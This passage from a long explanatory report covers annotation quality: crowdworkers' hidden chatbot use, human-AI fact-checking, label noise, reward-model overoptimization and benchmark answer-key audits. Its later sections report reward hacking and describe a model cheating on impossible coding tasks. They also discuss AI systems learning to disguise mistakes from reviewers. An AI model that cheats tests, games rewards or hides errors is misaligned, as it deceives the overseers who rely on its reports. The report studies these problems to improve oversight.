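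Model suggestions are more useful when only one person will label each item. If a developer plans to take a majority vote, at least some annotators should label the item before they see any suggestion. Comparing their first answers with their later ones would also show how often the suggestions change people's minds.

### Annotators who secretly use chatbots

Annotators who ask a chatbot for the answer can introduce the same shared errors without the developer knowing. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. The classifier identified 33–46% of the workers' summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. But there were only 46 summaries, and using a chatbot is more tempting for writing a summary than for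 choosing a label.

The latest evidence suggests that chatbot use is much rarer on Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of their work on Prolific. These workers used ChatGPT for 1% of the about 713,000 submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

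The true rate could be higher, because the histories covered only ChatGPT and about three-quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. People who use AI for paid tasks may also be less willing to share their chat histories. But the true rate could also be lower, because weekly ChatGPT users probably use it for paid tasks more than other workers do.

Rates of suspected chatbot use can differ widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk as likely chatbot users. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some may have been working together.

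If these rates applied to labelling, chatbot users would outnumber the others in about 0.03% of three-person votes at the 1% rate and in 93% at the 84% rate. If they all gave the same answers, they would decide those votes.

Xu and Malkin mainly looked for people who copied text from the survey and pasted text from elsewhere, or who pasted an answer to every open question. They also asked participants whether they had used AI. On Mechanical Turk, 39% admitted using it, but nobody on Prolific did, including those flagged for pasting. Two researchers then read the answers and judged which ones looked AI-written. The other checks had already flagged 80% of the participants these researchers suspected.

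Counting browser tab switches gave the same result as the main checks for 80% of participants. This was only slightly better than assuming that nobody used a chatbot, which would have matched the main checks for 77%, since they flagged only 23%. Looking for suspiciously fast work wouldn't have helped either, because the flagged participants tended to take longer. Nobody knew who had really used a chatbot, so these comparisons show only how far the methods agree.

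General-purpose AI detectors have also performed poorly. Veselovsky and colleagues tested one, GPTZero, on ten summaries written by ChatGPT, and it detected six. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) reports that looking for signatures of AI-generated text worked better and also picked out irrelevant answers.

These methods all work better on written answers than on labels, because clicking "offensive" leaves no text to examine. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't check. Gold-standard items may not reveal AI use, since a chatbot can often answer them correctly. Workers also risked little by using AI, because researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions known to forbid AI.

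Making cheating harder can change how people save effort. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5% of participants of using a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Because a few workers are responsible for most chatbot use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking each worker's record across many studies. In their data, removing the top 5% of users would have cut the rate of chatbot use from 1% to 0.4%.

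### Dividing items by the AI's confidence

A developer can accept the AI's label when the AI is confident and send the remaining items to people, instead of having people check every suggestion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, tested this on fact-checking with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate.

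The AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached that verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of people recruited on Prolific.

People did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. Their majority vote was right on 71.3% of these, and the AI on 60.5%. The benefit of giving these sentences to people is

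gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items)

or 14.6% × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The estimate may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

### When help leads to over-reliance

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. The table shows individual accuracy with no help and with two of the nine. The figure of 45% is an estimate based on the other two figures in its row:

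| Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. People also relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with only a confidence score. Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. With these, people still interpreted the evidence themselves but didn't have to find it.

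In another version, people saw two outputs from the same AI fact-checker, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either. People may have ignored the material because there was so much of it. Offering people who reached 80% accuracy a bonus equal to an hour's pay didn't significantly raise overall accuracy or prevent over-reliance, even though the bonus was much more generous than the one Beck and colleagues offered.

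Jain and colleagues later gathered enough ratings to take a majority vote of people who had seen the quotations. Using these votes for the low-confidence sentences raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the earlier combination of the AI and people without help. But practice probably explains part of this difference, since many of the later participants may have done the task before. In a third round, combining the AI with practised people who had no help reached 90.3%. By then, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Developers therefore need to keep testing whether a form of help still works as annotators gain experience.

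### Results on a wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, found much smaller gains. It compared people recruited on Prolific with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and people's majority vote on 49.9%. Dividing the questions between the AI and people by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone, which was too small for the study to detect reliably.

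People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so accuracy could not have exceeded 77.8% even if each question had gone to whichever of the two would answer it correctly. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions only people would get right. Experts might have improved accuracy more than these lay participants, especially on the science questions.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly. People tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right, which is a form of anchoring.

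In another test, the AI split each question into smaller parts and asked people to answer the parts it was unsure about. This helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI might ask people to check the advice but never ask them whether the other AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

People could also be especially useful for detecting deception. In one set of conversations, they were right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%, and they tended to notice manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats. But on the deception questions, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. Developers would need another way to choose which cases people should check, and Xu and colleagues suggest testing measurements of the model's internal activity. Researchers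 behind this work have since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to start by combining people and AI to build better judges.

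## How label errors pass into models and test scores

Training adjusts a model to match its labels, whether or not they are correct. Random errors mostly increase the amount of labelled data needed, while errors in a consistent direction teach the model something false.

### Random and one-sided errors in training

Suppose annotators mark each comment as offensive (+1) or fine (−1), and accidentally flip the correct label with probability e. For offensive comments, the average label is then

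(1 − e) × 1 + e × (−1) = 1 − 2e

and for fine comments it is −(1 − 2e). The gap between the two averages is the signal a model learns from, and the flips have shrunk it by a factor of 1 − 2e. If the two labels are equally common, they are as scattered overall as before. Random scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. This explains the rough rule for choosing between more items and more labels per item: making up for the weaker signal takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many if annotators flip 10% of labels, four times as many at 25%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

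Given enough data, a model trained on randomly flipped labels still learns which label is more likely for each kind of comment, but its probabilities are too close to 50%. If 95% of one kind of comment are offensive and annotators flip a quarter of all labels, only 72.5% of those comments are labelled "offensive". Reward models have the same problem. An answer that people really prefer 95% of the time should score 2.9 points above the other answer, but randomly flipping a quarter of the labels cuts the lead to 1.0.

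One-sided label errors can change which label a model predicts. Suppose annotators miss 40% of blast cells and never raise a false alarm. If 70% of the cells that look a certain way are blasts, only 42% will be labelled "blast", so a model that picks the more common label will call them all healthy. The model will flag a cell only if its chance of being a blast is above about 83%. Extra labels with the same bias only make the 42% estimate more precise. Image models in the blood-cell experiments repeated most of the crowd's misses for this reason.

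A developer who knows the miss rate from gold-standard items can correct this error by dividing 42% by 0.6, which recovers the 70%. That works only if annotators miss blasts at the same rate whatever the cell looks like. If annotators call a comment offensive whenever it contains a swear word, their errors depend on the comment's wording, so no single rate can correct for them, and the model learns to detect swearing.

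### Why optimisation finds a reward model's errors

Developers look for high-scoring answers both when they use a reward model to train a chatbot and when they only use it to pick the best of several answers. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly, and the true quality of those answers varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The remaining answer contains a convincing but made-up citation, which earns it a score of 10 although its true quality is −3. The developer samples several answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score:

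| Answers sampled | Chance of keeping a flawed answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |

This reward model would appear almost perfect in a test on ordinary answers. But quality peaks at about 70 samples and then falls, while its score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which true reward falls as reward from the imperfect measure rises.

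Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022. Real annotators would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model took their place. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels, optimised answers against those, and tracked the gold score as the answers moved further from what the original chatbot would have written. The gold score rose and then fell. When they sampled many answers and kept the best, it followed the curve

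gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the effect appears in reinforcement learning too.

The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the decline came from the trained reward models learning its preferences imperfectly, not from annotator error. A reward model trained on human labels also learns the annotators' shared biases. A gold model trained on human labels would have the same biases, so scoring with it would not reveal them. The experiment therefore probably understates the problem.

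Newer work has not found an easy solution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Some reward models now write out their reasoning before giving a score. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these do better on validation tests, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once developers use them to train a chatbot. This may be because validation tests contain few of the answers that fool a reward model.

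*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The chatbot apologised more and more until training collapsed. The withdrawn GPT-4o update was a subtler case, because users did like the answers.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends training several reward models and distrusting scores on which they disagree. This should catch errors that one model happened to learn, but not a bias in the labels they all learned from. Another remedy is to have people label the answers that win, though this helps only if they notice the errors. In the example above, someone who checks winners from 1,000 samples will see the made-up citation 63% of the time, instead of once in 1,000 answers.

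### What a wrong answer key does to a score

Suppose a test has two possible answers per question, a model is right with probability a, and the answer key is wrong with probability e. If their errors are independent, the model gets a mark when it and the key are both right, with probability a(1 − e), and also when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. So

observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

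If 5% of the answers in a key for two-choice questions are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. Differences between models shrink by the factor 1 − 2e, where e is the key's error rate, just as the training signal does. On open-ended questions, a model's wrong answer seldom matches a wrong answer in the key, so models get almost no credit for wrong answers.

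A model can outscore a perfectly accurate one by giving the same wrong answers as the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions, so a perfectly accurate model scores 95%. Another model is right on 97% of the questions whose key is correct. On the others, it gives the key's wrong answer 80% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. It scores 96.2%, although only 93.2% of its answers are right. This could happen if the model learned from the same faulty textbook as the test's writers, or from annotators with the same bias.

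Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. If each question has two possible answers and 5% of the key is wrong, about a third of the answers marked wrong for a 90% accurate model are correct. For a 99% accurate model, the share is 84%.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In the best-known early audit, published in 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined the test sets of ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used an algorithm to flag labels that trained models confidently contradicted, then asked crowd workers to check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which put the average error rate across the test sets at at least 3.3%.

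The rate is much higher in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and a question went to human reviewers only if leading models failed it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this screening.

This filter keeps difficult questions, but also questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 10% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly but never match a wrong key. Of every 100 submissions, 18 sound questions and all 10 faulty ones pass, so the error rate rises from 10% to 36%. Human reviewers then have to find the faulty ones, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's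 Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of those tools and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. HLE's makers then ran their own check on similar questions, in which experts rejected 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to reject an answer. The rule for combining expert judgements therefore accounts for much of the gap between the two audits.

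In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts reviewed each one, AI models tried it eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so the 73% that were revised or left uncertain did not all have wrong answers. The models' score gains after the revisions suggest that the wording or answer changed in roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. Most models gained about 30 to 38 points on those questions and about 8 to 10 points on the full text-only set, which gives that share if scores on the other questions stayed the same.

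Corrections can also change which model looks better. On the changed questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 14.4% under the old answer key, but they scored 48.9% and 52.5% under the new one. Gemini stayed ahead on the full set, but its lead fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The new key may slightly favour the answers AI models tend to give, because the experts could see models' suggestions when they revised it.

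The Center for AI Safety now maintains HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that it keeps correcting, for use once models reach what Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling" of the original. HLE-Diamond is a smaller, refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as part of the company's index for ranking models.

### Audits of coding and physics tests

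A cleaned benchmark can still contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and a model's solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI built it in 2024 by having three developers review each of 1,699 candidates and discarding about two-thirds of them. In early 2026, OpenAI re-examined 138 problems from the set that its models often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them, which means at least 16% of the full set is faulty.

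Physics tests have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed 98 of 202 questions on every attempt. The reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to a faulty question or answer key, four to the automatic grader and eight to the model. Removing the 86 faulty questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

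The higher score isn't independent evidence that the reviewers were right, because removing any 86 questions that a model always fails would raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%, whether or not the questions were faulty. The results for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are more convincing because experts reviewed all 50 questions, including those the model had answered correctly. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 of them and dropped the other, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

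Many of the faults came from missing information. A question in CritPt, another of the six, asked for an energy without saying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. In PHYBench, most of the errors came from the grading program, so better experts would not have prevented them. The program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, the same quantity written differently.

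Experts make mistakes even when answering questions they wrote themselves. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first seemed to get several wrong. When the team checked with the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answer matched the corrected one each time. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues don't report how many solutions changed, so the study gives no error rate. They ran each model only once, and some specialists had used AI to help solve the problems, which could have introduced errors that the models share.

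Checking the questions where models disagree with the answer key is an efficient way to find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked the exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answers in a key of 25 multiple-choice questions. But this method can't find mistakes that the models share with the key. If a key has ten errors and a model makes the same mistake on three of them, an audit of the model's failures can find only the other seven. The model's score still includes three undeserved marks, so the corrected test overstates its ability. Auditors can estimate how often this happens by also checking a random sample of the model's answers that were marked correct.

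### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Reviewers must judge most of what AI systems write without an answer key. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the mistakes left in such work will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch, because training on reviewers' approval discourages only the mistakes that people notice. In safety research, for example, a reviewer may have to judge how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. The paper describes human judgement on such questions as systematically flawed, and warns that a wrong verdict could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

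The first part of the argument is close to a matter of arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that more mistakes get through. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes in some body of work, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Training might remove each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. Or the system might learn to disguise half of the obvious mistakes that training would otherwise have removed:

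| | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Share that reviewers catch | Number they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74% | 26 |
| Training removes mistakes | 8 | 18 | 35% | 17 |
| Training disguises half of them | 8 | 54 | 20% | 49 |

Whether training removes a model's mistakes or disguises them, the ones that remain are harder to catch. But when training removes mistakes, fewer get past reviewers than before. The danger depends on how often training disguises mistakes instead of removing them.

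Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found some evidence in 2024 that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers. Crowd workers also missed most of the factual errors in answers with an authoritative tone, so a chatbot could win their approval by sounding more certain without becoming more accurate.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* concedes that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It cites a system card (a developer's report on its own model) which says that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Recognising that a solution to an impossible task is wrong takes no subtle judgement. But this is weak reassurance, because errors that people missed can't appear in such reports.

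Adding reviewers who share the same blind spot won't help. Similarly, the paper argues that ten studies that each suggest a system is safe may provide little more assurance than one if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

The physics audits suggest that review is likely to work when experts can recalculate an answer. Specialists had missed errors in their own solutions but could recognise them once a model's different answer gave them a reason to recalculate. Safety research often has no such calculation to repeat. The paper proposes testing the argument on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, and on finished research projects whose results the AI system hasn't seen. It also proposes a test in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help. Running this test on a model before and after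 training on approval would show whether the second team misses more or fewer errors after the training.
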